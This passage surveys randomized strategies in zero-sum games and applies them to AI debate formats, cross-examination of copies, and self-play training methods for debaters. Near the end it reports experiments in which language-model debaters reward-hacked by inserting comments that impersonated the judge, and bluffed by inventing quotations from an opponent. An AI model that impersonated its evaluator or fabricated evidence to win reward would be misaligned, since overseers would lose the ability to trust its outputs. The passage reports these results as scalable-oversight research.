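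Finding the best mixture of at most k pure strategies is NP-hard, however, and Afiouni and colleagues prove that the best supports for different k may have no strategy in common. For example, suppose argument P wins with probability 0.6 against either of two objections. Argument Q wins with probability 1.0 against the first and 0.3 against the second, and argument R does the reverse. The best single argument is P, but the best pair is Q and R, played with equal probability, which guarantees a 0.65 chance of winning. A prover that starts with P and looks for one argument to add gains nothing, because the no-prover uses whichever objection the new argument handles badly.

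The guarantee also depends on the probabilities. Afiouni and colleagues show that a longer list can be worse if every entry must be equally likely. In the game with arguments A and B, whose value is 0.7, the best list of three entries (A, B, B) guarantees 0.667. The best list of four guarantees only 0.65, and a list of five with two As reaches 0.7. With fair coins, a second toss doesn't improve the guarantee, but a third raises it to 0.6875.

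### Games with a tiny value

The theorem limits the loss to ε, so it guarantees nothing useful when the value is below ε. An inspection game with 2¹⁰⁰ places and a single look has a value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For a list of 3,466 places, the theorem guarantees only more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ − 0.1, which is negative. Any list that leaves out even one place guarantees exactly 0, because the liar can pick that place. To guarantee any chance of catching the liar, the challenger must give every place positive probability, which takes 100 random bits.

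This loss is the game's entire value, but it is negligible as an absolute difference. Every strategy in this game, including the one that always inspects the same place, has an exploitability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Approximating the value to within a constant factor also requires telling a value of zero from a tiny positive one. Any statement of the form "for every y there is a z such that R(y, z) holds", where R is easy to check, gives a game in which the no-prover chooses y, the yes-prover chooses z, and the referee accepts if R(y, z) holds. If the statement is false, some y defeats every z, so the value is 0. If it is true, a yes-prover that picks z uniformly at random wins with probability at least 2^(-n), where n is the length of z, so the value is positive.

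A method that estimates every value to within a constant factor would therefore decide all such statements. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* concludes that estimating to within a constant factor is strictly harder than estimating to within a fixed margin, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most researchers consider unlikely. A result of Luby and Nisan implies that constant-factor estimation can be done in polynomial memory, but whether the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy is open.

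A refereed game with a gap avoids the problem because the honest prover wins with probability at least 2/3. If a game involves a search among 2¹⁰⁰ places, its designer has to raise the game's value first, as the redundant code does in the inspection game.

### Many rounds

The sampling theorem also applies to games with many rounds, although the number of pure strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. In the earlier ten-round example, each prover has 2⁶⁹⁹⁰⁵⁰ pure strategies. About 24 million of them are enough to keep the loss to 0.1, and picking one takes 25 random bits. The number of random bits grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation, so a referee with private channels has time to send them.

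A prover could not submit the list, though. Its 24 million plans contain 699,050 answers each, about 17 trillion bits in total, and its size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The method that removes randomness from one-turn games therefore fails here, as expected, since games with many rounds can decide every problem in EXP.

Koller and Megiddo prove in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996) that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one whose support is no larger than the game tree. Two strategies look the same to an opponent if they make each sequence of moves with the same probability, and a limited number of plans can reproduce any such set of probabilities. In the ten-round example, 699,050 of these probabilities can vary freely, so at most 699,051 plans are needed. This is fewer than the sampling theorem gives, and the equivalence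 is exact, but the plans may have unequal probabilities.

A player that starts from a behaviour strategy can find the smaller support in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the player has imperfect recall and knows only the probabilities of its sequences of moves, the problem is NP-hard.

A prover with perfect recall can randomize each answer as it gives it, instead of drawing a complete plan at random at the start. In the example, it makes ten yes-or-no choices. Simulating any biased coin takes at most two fair tosses on average, so the prover needs at most 20 tosses on average.

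Kalyanaraman and Umans show that a player can also reuse randomness when it plays the same game T times. With n pure strategies, Freund and Schapire's method can use as many as T log n bits if it draws fresh randomness for each game. Kalyanaraman and Umans's variant needs a number of bits proportional to log n + log log T + log(1/ε) for all T games, and with high probability the average result gets worse by only about ε. For 1,024 pure strategies and a million games, the original method may use ten million bits. With ε = 0.1, the variant needs about 18 bits, times a constant.

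### Where the randomness has to fall

The *entropy* of a policy measures, in bits, how unpredictable its output is. In the game with arguments A and B, the optimal mixture has 0.97 bits of entropy. A prover that always argues B but chooses at random between two equivalent wordings in each of 100 places has 100 bits, yet it guarantees only 0.5 because objection C works against every version. A prover that tosses one fair coin to choose between A and B, and never varies the wording of either, guarantees 0.65.

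The entropy of a language model's output therefore doesn't determine how exploitable the model is as a debater. A nearly deterministic policy can be close to optimal if its few random bits decide between arguments that call for different objections, or if one argument holds up against every objection, so no randomness is needed. Randomizing between two arguments with the same weakness doesn't help. If objection D limits each of them to a winning probability of 0.4, it limits every mixture of them to 0.4.

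## AI debate formats in which debaters move unseen

In an AI debate, two language models argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Each debater states an answer, the two argue for a fixed number of statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hope that good play will lead both debaters to tell the truth, because they expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie.

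This is close to a refereed game, although the judge is a person or a weaker model instead of a known program, and the debaters have limited computing power. Whether a debater has reason to randomize depends on what it can't see when it writes, and that differs between formats:

| Format | What a debater cannot see when it writes |
|---|---|
| Turn-taking | The opponent's private reasoning |
| Prover-estimator debate | The opponent's private reasoning |
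| Simultaneous rounds | The opponent's private reasoning and its statement for the current round |
| Cross-examination of copies | The same as in simultaneous rounds; in addition, a copy that answers questions cannot see anything that happened after its creation |

### When every statement is public

In a turn-taking debate, each debater reads everything the other has written before replying. Irving and colleagues model the judge of such a debate as a polynomial-time program. In a debate of two statements, the answer is "yes" if Alice can make a statement that the program accepts no matter how Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations, and with polynomially many statements the debate can settle every question in PSPACE. Alice's best plan is to pick, at each turn, a statement from which she can still win however Bob replies. She doesn't need to randomize, and neither do players of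 other games where all moves are visible.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The objection and the reply each respond to something the other debater has already written, so neither debater has to guess.

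Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a digit and each claimed a label, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else, and chose their moves by searching the game tree. With six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, it picked the honest label 88.9 percent of the time. The honest debater won 90.4 percent of games when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first, so seeing the opponent's move helped a little. When the liar no longer had to name its false label before play and could win if the classifier chose any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of games.

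*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and does not analyze it. The PSPACE theorem covers optimal play only in the turn-taking version, with debaters that have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues prefer to speak of Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, because some versions of debate have simultaneous turns and because a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. A debater may have read every statement and still be unable to work out what its opponent has worked out, much like a card player who can't see the other's hand.

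Their remedy is to let each debater read the opponent's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) from earlier steps. They expect this to make approximately perfect play easier to learn and deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

### Stating odds instead of guessing

Limited computing power can leave an honest debater guessing even when the transcript is public. Suppose a dishonest debater's case depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to challenge one subclaim, it faces the inspection game with a single inspection, and the best it can guarantee is a 1 percent chance of finding the false one, by picking at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note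 that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, one debater (the prover) splits a claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give every subclaim a probability of 0.99, and the prover can't find an estimate that is clearly too low. Because the estimator can express its uncertainty, it doesn't have to guess which subclaim is false.

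An honest prover that always answers correctly, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, has one fixed strategy that wins against any estimator, however powerful, even if the estimator knows it. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct its strategy by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the prover's strategy must be fixed first. They therefore treat the debate as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its own. They define a strategy as a function from the question and the messages so far to the next message, so it is a pure strategy, and neither guarantee depends on keeping a choice secret from the opponent.

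The estimator's guarantee is thus weaker than the one in the definition of a refereed game, which requires a single strategy that works against every opponent. If the prover changes its strategy, the estimator may need a new one.

There is a cost for honest provers too. The format works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true isn't stable, because lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 can overturn the conclusion. The estimator can then defeat the argument even if every subclaim is true. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and a revision of July 2026 corrected it.)

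An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. If the answer is "yes", the first debater has a single strategy with limited running time that has at least a fixed chance of winning, whatever the second debater does.

### When both debaters write at once

Turn-taking may favor whoever speaks first or last. To correct this, Irving and colleagues suggested running the debate twice with the roles exchanged, giving one side bonus points as in Go, or having both debaters write at the same time. They warned that simultaneous debates may be "noisier or harder to learn", since general Nash equilibria then replace optimal play.

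Later experiments adopted simultaneous writing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. In each of three rounds, the debaters saw the arguments from earlier rounds and wrote their next ones at the same time, in at most 150 words each. Each debater also had a private scratchpad. Language-model judges picked the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate.

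Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used three simultaneous rounds in their main runs, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and images. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these two experiments and an earlier one with human debaters found that judges do worse with a single model arguing for an answer than with a debate, if that answer is wrong half the time. This is evidence for debate in general, but it doesn't show whether hiding the debaters' current statements makes a difference.

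Hidden statements often don't matter. In the vacation example, if Alice and Bob name their destinations at the same time and the judge can rank all destinations consistently, each should name the best one. But if the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, then every choice loses to another, so both debaters should choose among the three at random.

Randomizing can also help an honest debater that has the truth on its side. In an invented debate, the honest debater can open with argument A or argument B. Its opponent writes an opening at the same time, and the word limit leaves room to rebut only one of the two in advance. The honest debater's chances of winning the whole debate are:

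| | Opponent prepared for A | Opponent prepared for B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater opens with A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Honest debater opens with B | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Always opening with A guarantees the honest debater a 0.5 probability of winning, and always opening with B guarantees 0.6, so the pure maximin is 0.6. If the debater opens with A with probability p, it wins with probability 0.9 − 0.4p against an opponent prepared for A and 0.6 + 0.3p against one prepared for B. These are equal at p = 3/7, which guarantees about 0.729. The opponent can keep the debater from doing better by preparing for A with probability 3/7, so the value of the game is about 0.729. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin toss guarantees 0.70, which is nearly as good.

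In the formats of Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, arguments stay hidden only until the round ends, so the opponent can respond to the opening in the second round. Preparing a response in advance lets the opponent answer only one round earlier, so the numbers in the table should move closer together as debates get longer. Nobody can respond to the last round, however, so a debater may still have reason to randomize its closing statement.

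### Questioning a copy

A more elaborate format hides some of the debate from a debater's own copies. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates about tricky physics questions that they ran with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or controlled how the judge saw the problem. The researchers therefore had both debaters write their arguments at the same time, then do the same with their objections to each other's arguments. The debate then continued on one of the disputed objections.

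This exposed a problem with ambiguous words. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply the water spills over. The dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning suited the objection it had to answer.

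Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent, made right after the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy has no access to the objection that came next, so it can't pick whichever meaning avoids it. If it answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers that the phrase includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes.

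They claim that these copies raise the class of problems a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class that Feigenbaum and colleagues found for games in which the yes-prover has imperfect recall. Their argument concerns a computation with exponentially many steps and a memory too large for the judge to read. A liar claims a false final result. The honest debater wants to find the error by repeatedly halving the computation, but the liar can describe the memory at the midpoint vaguely and fill in the details later to suit itself.

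Suppose copies of the liar, made at the start, answer questions such as "What is bit 17 of the memory after step 1,000?" For each bit, they give one answer more than half the time. These majority answers form a complete table of the computation, which must contain an error because the table's result is false. The honest debater tracks the error by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains. If the liar's account of that step matches the table, the judge can see that the step is invalid. If it differs from the table at some bit, the honest debater asks copies for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts the liar.

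The honest debater must know the table to follow the error. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does because the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other will answer, or at least with what probabilities. One commenter on their post objected that copies need not know this, because two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each study its own puzzle, even if they could read each other's thoughts.

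An honest debater that knows the liar's strategy can choose a best response without randomizing. But this shows only that every dishonest strategy has a winning reply. Suppose the liar privately draws one of many false tables before the debate, and all its copies answer from that one. The honest debater may know the probability of each table but not which one the liar drew. It could then pursue the error in the majority table while every copy consistently described a different one, leaving it no contradiction to quote. The assumption that the debaters know everything about each other rules this out. A format without this assumption would need another safeguard, such as the redundant code that makes errors easy to find in the inspection game.

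### Copies that toss separate coins

An honest debater's copies have an advantage over a liar's because they can agree on factual questions without coordinating, by each giving the true answer. But they may still disagree about wording, or about questions so obscure that the answer is arbitrary. The rules let the questioner ask a moderate number of times, for example ten, and quote whichever answer it likes. If a copy gives an unusual answer 5 percent of the time, ten attempts produce at least one about 40 percent of the time, so an honest debater has a reason to answer as predictably as possible.

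The difficulty is greater if the honest debater has randomized. In the invented debate with arguments A and B, suppose the judge copies the honest debater just before it writes its opening and asks the copy which argument it opens with. The opponent doesn't hear the answer until it has finished preparing. The honest debater loses if the answer doesn't match its opening.

If the debater and the copy each choose A with probability 3/7, independently of each other, they match only 25 times in 49. Against an opponent prepared for B, the honest debater then wins with probability

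(3/7)² × 0.9 + (4/7)² × 0.6 ≈ 0.36.

Without a shared draw, the debater and its copy can guarantee at most 0.6, whatever probabilities they use. They reach 0.6 by always choosing B. If the debater draws A or B before the judge makes the copy, and records the result in private notes that the copy inherits, their choices always match and they can again guarantee 0.729.

The debater and its copy act as a single player with imperfect recall, because the copy must answer without knowing what the debater has written. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) describes perfect recall as a basic sanity condition, which Kuhn introduced to avoid certain pathologies. Cross-examination deliberately drops this condition, because a liar can't adapt its story to a debate it doesn't remember. Kuhn's theorem no longer applies, so a behaviour strategy can do much worse than a mixed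 one. Forgetting halved the guarantee in the game where the referee asks the same question twice, and here it removes the whole benefit of randomizing.

Barnes and colleagues noticed a related problem with their rules, which reward a debater for being unpredictable to a copy of itself on the other side while coordinating with copies on its own side. They believe the resulting game has no equilibrium, and illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies. Teammates must play the same move or lose, and they can't coordinate in secret.

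No equilibrium exists if both members of a team use the same probabilities. If each plays rock with probability r, they both play rock with probability r², so the team's chance of winning is a weighted sum of the squares of its three probabilities, with weights that depend on the other team. This sum is largest when one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so a team's best reply is always a single move. But every single move loses to another, so for any pair of strategies, at least one team would gain by switching.

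If we count the four copies as separate players, it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose uniformly at random, since no copy can do better by changing alone. This equilibrium is poor because teammates choose different moves two-thirds of the time. If teammates share a secret random draw, the game becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and each team should draw each move with probability 1/3.

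A language model that samples its words afresh each time behaves like the copies without a shared draw. Giving them the same random seed doesn't solve this, because they read different prompts and the same random numbers can lead them to different words. The choice has to be recorded where every copy can read it. Barnes and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for human debaters, in which a teammate leaves the room and later answers the question after reading the debate and the debater's notes up to the relevant point. As one commenter observed about a guessing game, a player who must produce the same word as its teammate does best to write it in the notes.

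The proposal to share activations between opponents conflicts with a debater's need to randomize in secret. If a debater randomly picks its closing argument in the first round so that its later copies will know it, an opponent that can read its activations will know it by the second round. If the debater waits until the last round to pick, the choice stays secret, but its earlier copies won't know it.

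### How much randomizing matters in a debate

Randomizing may matter little, mainly because a true claim may have an argument that wins whatever the opponent prepares, and the honest debater can then use it every time. Khan and colleagues found some support for this in a tournament between 20 debaters. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Kenton and colleagues also found this advantage with all their debaters, but it didn't grow as clearly with skill.

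These results are averages over opponents that had not prepared for one particular debater's habits. Such averages can be higher for the more exploitable strategy. Against an opponent that prepares for A and B equally often, always opening with B wins 75 percent of the time, and the optimal mixture wins 73 percent. A tournament with opponents like this would rank the fixed strategy higher, although its winning rate could fall to 60 percent against an opponent that learned of it.

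Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second debater reads the first one's argument for the current round before writing its own. They expected that the second debater might benefit from having the last word, but found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. This suggests that hiding the current argument didn't matter much for these models. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference either, so the debaters may have gained little from reading each other's arguments at all. The models were told to debate but not trained to, and Kenton and colleagues note that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

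The judge could also supply the randomness by sending the honest debater a secret random number, as a referee with private channels can. If the judge gives every copy of that debater the same number, the copies also choose the same argument. The judge doesn't need to know the arguments, but the debater has to learn to use the number to choose between them.

Alternatively, the judge can toss a public coin to decide who writes first, which leaves no statement hidden. In the invented debate, the honest debater wins with probability 0.6 if it writes first and 0.9 if it writes second, for an average of 0.75. This is slightly more than the 0.729 it can guarantee with simultaneous openings, and neither debater needs to randomize.

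In other debates, a random order is worse for the honest side than simultaneous moves. Suppose the honest debater relies on one of 104 witnesses, and the opponent can discredit 26 of them. If both choose at the same time, the honest debater can pick a witness at random and win 75 percent of the time. If it writes first, the opponent discredits its witness and wins, but if it writes second, it wins by picking a witness the opponent has left alone. Tossing a coin for the order therefore gives it a 50 percent chance of winning.

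## Training debaters by self-play

Nobody can work out a real debater's strategy from a table of winning probabilities. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play instead, in which a language model debates itself and reinforcement learning makes the winning arguments more likely. If a debater needs to mix its arguments in particular proportions, ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding those proportions and gives the debater no incentive to keep them.

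### Why reward favors a single argument

In the invented debate where the honest debater opens with A or B while its opponent prepares for one of them, let q be the probability that the opponent prepares for A. The advantage of A over B is then

(0.9 − 0.4q) − (0.6 + 0.3q) = 0.3 − 0.7q.

A learner that maximizes its reward against a fixed opponent ends up always playing A when q is below 3/7 and always playing B when q is above it. When q is exactly 3/7, A, B and every mixture of them win with probability 0.729. The learner then loses no reward by moving away from its optimal mixture, although only that mixture guarantees a 0.729 chance of winning against every opponent.

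Now train the two debaters in turn, each until it plays a best response to the other:

| Who has just adapted | Honest debater opens with | Opponent prepares for | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A | A | 0.5 |
| Honest debater | B | A | 0.9 |
| Opponent | B | B | 0.6 |
| Honest debater | A | B | 0.9 |

After the fourth stage the cycle starts again. The average winning probability is 0.725, so close to the value of the game that a developer who looked only at the average would not notice a problem. But a developer who stops training at any point gets a debater that either always opens with A, which guarantees a winning probability of only 0.5, or always opens with B, which guarantees only 0.6.

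Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some algorithms cannot represent a mixed strategy because they estimate the value of each move and play the one with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods can represent mixed strategies because they adjust the probabilities of the moves directly, but in self-play they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

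The A/B debate shows why small steps don't help much. Suppose both debaters learn at once, and each update changes a debater's log-odds of choosing A by the current difference in winning probability between its two options. With infinitely small steps, the debaters' probabilities of choosing A would circle around 3/7 forever. A finite step leaves the circle along a tangent and lands slightly outside it. Near 3/7, one loop takes about 37 updates, and the distance from 3/7 doubles about every 48 updates. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

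### Averaging over past policies

Over the cycle, the honest debater plays A and B half the time each. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees it 0.70, which is more than either policy guarantees alone.

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player computes a best response in every round to the average of the opponent's past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the players' average policies goes to zero.

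Suppose the honest debater starts with A against an opponent prepared for B. It plays A once more and then B eight times, because the opponent's early preparation for A counts in the opponent's average for a long time. After ten rounds, the honest debater's average policy plays A one time in five and guarantees 0.66. In round eleven it returns to A, and its average frequency of A keeps swinging around 3/7 by smaller and smaller amounts.

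A debater plays the average of its past versions by drawing one at random before each debate and following it to the end, which is a mixed strategy. If the judge questions copies of the debater, the draw has to come before the copying so that every copy follows the same version.

This method can take a lot of computation, because each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem and there may be many rounds. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks on small board games with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, the exploitability of the resulting strategy in a version of tic-tac-toe was still 0.29, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

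*Double oracle* also collects best responses, but it weights them by an equilibrium instead of equally. It tabulates how the policies found so far do against one another, computes the equilibrium of that table, and adds a policy that is a best response to that equilibrium. In the A/B debate, it finds the right mixture as soon as it has both openings and both preparations. In larger games, it can need very many policies.

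A related method that takes less compute is to train the latest model against a pool of earlier opponents, so that it keeps its ability to beat them. This doesn't produce a mixture by itself. If half the opponents in the pool prepare for A and half for B, B is the better opening, so training produces a debater that always opens with B and guarantees 0.6. To get a mixture, the developer would have to deploy a debater drawn at random from a pool instead of the latest one.

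### Minimizing regret

A player's *external regret* is the difference between what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have won and what the player actually won. If both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to optimal.

Let u be the honest debater's average result over many debates, and let ε₁ and ε₀ be the average regrets of the honest debater and its opponent. The honest debater's best fixed strategy would have won u + ε₁ against the opponent's average strategy. This is at least the value v, because a best response to any opponent strategy wins at least v. The opponent's best fixed strategy would have held the honest debater's average strategy to u − ε₀, so that average strategy guarantees u − ε₀, which is at least v − ε₁ − ε₀.

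In the four-stage cycle, u is 0.725 and both regrets are 0.025, so the average strategy guarantees 0.70, as a fair coin does. Repeating the cycle never reduces the regrets, but regret-minimizing algorithms drive both toward zero. The best known of these for games with hidden information is counterfactual regret minimization (Zinkevich et al., 2007), which minimizes regret separately at each information set and weights the results so that regret falls in the whole game. On the tic-tac-toe variant where fictitious play stayed at an exploitability of 0.29, a version of this algorithm reached 0.0004 in the same number of rounds.

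A debater has too many possible statements to keep a tally for each. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies learners that can only obtain a best response to the opponent's past play. If the best responses are exact, an efficient learner's regret grows like √N in some games with N possible statements, which is too large to be useful when N is 2¹⁰⁰. If the learner adds random noise to the past results before it picks the best statement, its expected regret after T rounds is at most about √(T ln N). With 100-bit statements, the average regret per round then falls to 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

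The noise has little effect when one statement is clearly better than the rest. When two have done about equally well, the noise determines which one is chosen, so the opponent can't predict the choice. Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of adding noise in AI debates and report better outcomes than their baselines in some settings.

### Making the latest policy converge

In these methods, the average strategy over training comes close to the optimum, but the latest policy may not. Developers normally keep the latest policy, so it would be more convenient if that one converged. Perolat and colleagues showed in 2021 that a penalty for straying from a reference policy can make the latest policy converge.

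In *magnetic mirror descent*, each update chooses the new policy π that maximizes

(expected payoff of π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy).

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy ρ is the reference, or "magnet", and α sets how strongly it pulls. The last term keeps each update small, and a larger η allows larger steps. If ρ gives every move the same probability, the first penalty acts as an entropy bonus.

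*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) gives a simple form of the update for a uniform ρ. The update multiplies each move's probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the move's current expected payoff, raises the result to the power 1/(1 + αη), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The policy stops changing when each move's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α).

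With η = 1 and α = 0, this is the rule that spirals outward in the A/B debate. A positive α also divides the log-odds by 1 + αη in every update, which pulls the policy inward. With α = 0.1, each update removes about 8 percent of the remaining distance to the point where learning stops. At that point, the honest debater opens with A with probability 0.416 and the opponent prepares for A with probability 0.477. The honest debater's strategy guarantees 0.725, and its exploitability is 0.004.

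With α = 0.5, the honest debater's probability of A settles at 0.470, and its exploitability rises to 0.017. With α = 0.01, the pull is too weak for this step size, and play continues to spiral outward.

*NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed uniform magnet, magnetic mirror descent converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where better moves are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. The resulting strategy's exploitability therefore never reaches zero. Moving the magnet or gradually reducing α might fix this, but *NashDreamer* reports no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges under either change.

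Perolat and colleagues (2022) used a related algorithm, R-NaD, to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. R-NaD puts the penalty into the rewards. A player loses reward for departing from the reference, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The algorithm updates the reference from time to time.

If we let the A/B debate settle with α = 0.1, then repeat with the result as the new reference, the two probabilities move from 0.416 and 0.477 to 0.404 and 0.435, and then to 0.419 and 0.420. The optimum is 0.429 for both.

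### Seven thousand runs on board and dice games

Methods that rely on past policies or regrets became popular because researchers believed that generic policy-gradient methods fail when moves are hidden. Rudolph and colleagues questioned this belief. PPO, the most widely used of the generic methods, has the three ingredients of magnetic mirror descent. It maximizes the expected payoff, can include an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update.

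To test it against the specialized methods, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bet on dice they can only partly see. The others are tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board with hidden moves, each under two rules for what happens when a player tries an occupied cell. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test in earlier work.

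They compared seven algorithms:

- one based on fictitious play,
- one based on double oracle,
- one based on counterfactual regret minimization,
- R-NaD,
- three generic policy-gradient methods, among which they count magnetic mirror descent.

For every combination of game and algorithm, tuning covered 50 settings with three random seeds each, and evaluation covered the five best settings with ten new seeds each. This took 5,250 runs for tuning and 1,750 for evaluation, each of 10 million steps.

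The three generic methods did best and were roughly equal. R-NaD and the method based on fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The regret-based method was never competitive, and the double-oracle method wasn't competitive in most games. In tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, only one in ten of the double-oracle method's settings got exploitability below about 0.79, while a check of magnetic mirror descent gave an estimate of about 0.14.

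In one of the two Hex games, the double-oracle method found an equilibrium with some seeds under several of its settings. In that game the first player has a pure strategy that always wins, even though it can't see the opponent's moves. Rudolph and colleagues print the strategy and suspect that no such strategy exists on a four-by-four board.

The entropy bonus made a large difference. The generic methods had the lowest average exploitability with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who kept the default could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work in such games.

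Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and that all the algorithms might improve with more training. *NashDreamer* has since used both R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent to train players that also learn a model of the game.

These results come from games with few legal moves, in which agents start without prior training. The convergence proofs generally assume that the learner can set the probability of every move in each situation separately. A language model's moves are paragraphs, and training it on one debate changes how it argues in others. So it is only a conjecture that the same remedies would work for debaters.

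### Experiments that trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate questions about a long text. Each debater defended one of two answers, which was wrong half the time. The researchers used a form of preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of its recorded arguments to favor the better one. Language-model judges answered more accurately after debates between models trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. The researchers measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints from training.

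Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters with full reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticizes it. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. One model plays both roles and learns from both, so the opponent is always the current policy.

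They were mainly interested in *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they trained Alice without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and didn't fall afterward, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without him. Training on the correct answers produced an accuracy of 77.3 percent.

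In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favored. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. In most runs, Kenton and colleagues told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because only criticism earned him reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another project that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and there too accuracy rose but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

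When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. In the settle-or-press toy game, the bluffer did best to bluff only one time in three because the opponent could challenge the bluff. Alice cannot challenge Bob when the debate ends with his critique, and the weak judge often believed him. Adding a rebuttal from Alice improved both the judge's performance and the accuracy of her solutions.

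Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling. They played each version of Alice against versions of Bob from 5 percent of the training run earlier and later, and tested each version of Bob against Alice in the same way. Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through training and Bob until about 25 percent. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

This result is reassuring for their format, but it is weak evidence about formats with hidden statements. Bob always reads Alice's solution before he writes, so neither debater has to guess the other's current move, and in theory neither needs to randomize. In a simultaneous debate, a test like this could miss a cycle that takes most of the training run, because versions 5 percent of the run apart would be very similar. Averaging over questions could hide faster cycles if the debaters were at different points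 of the cycle on different questions.

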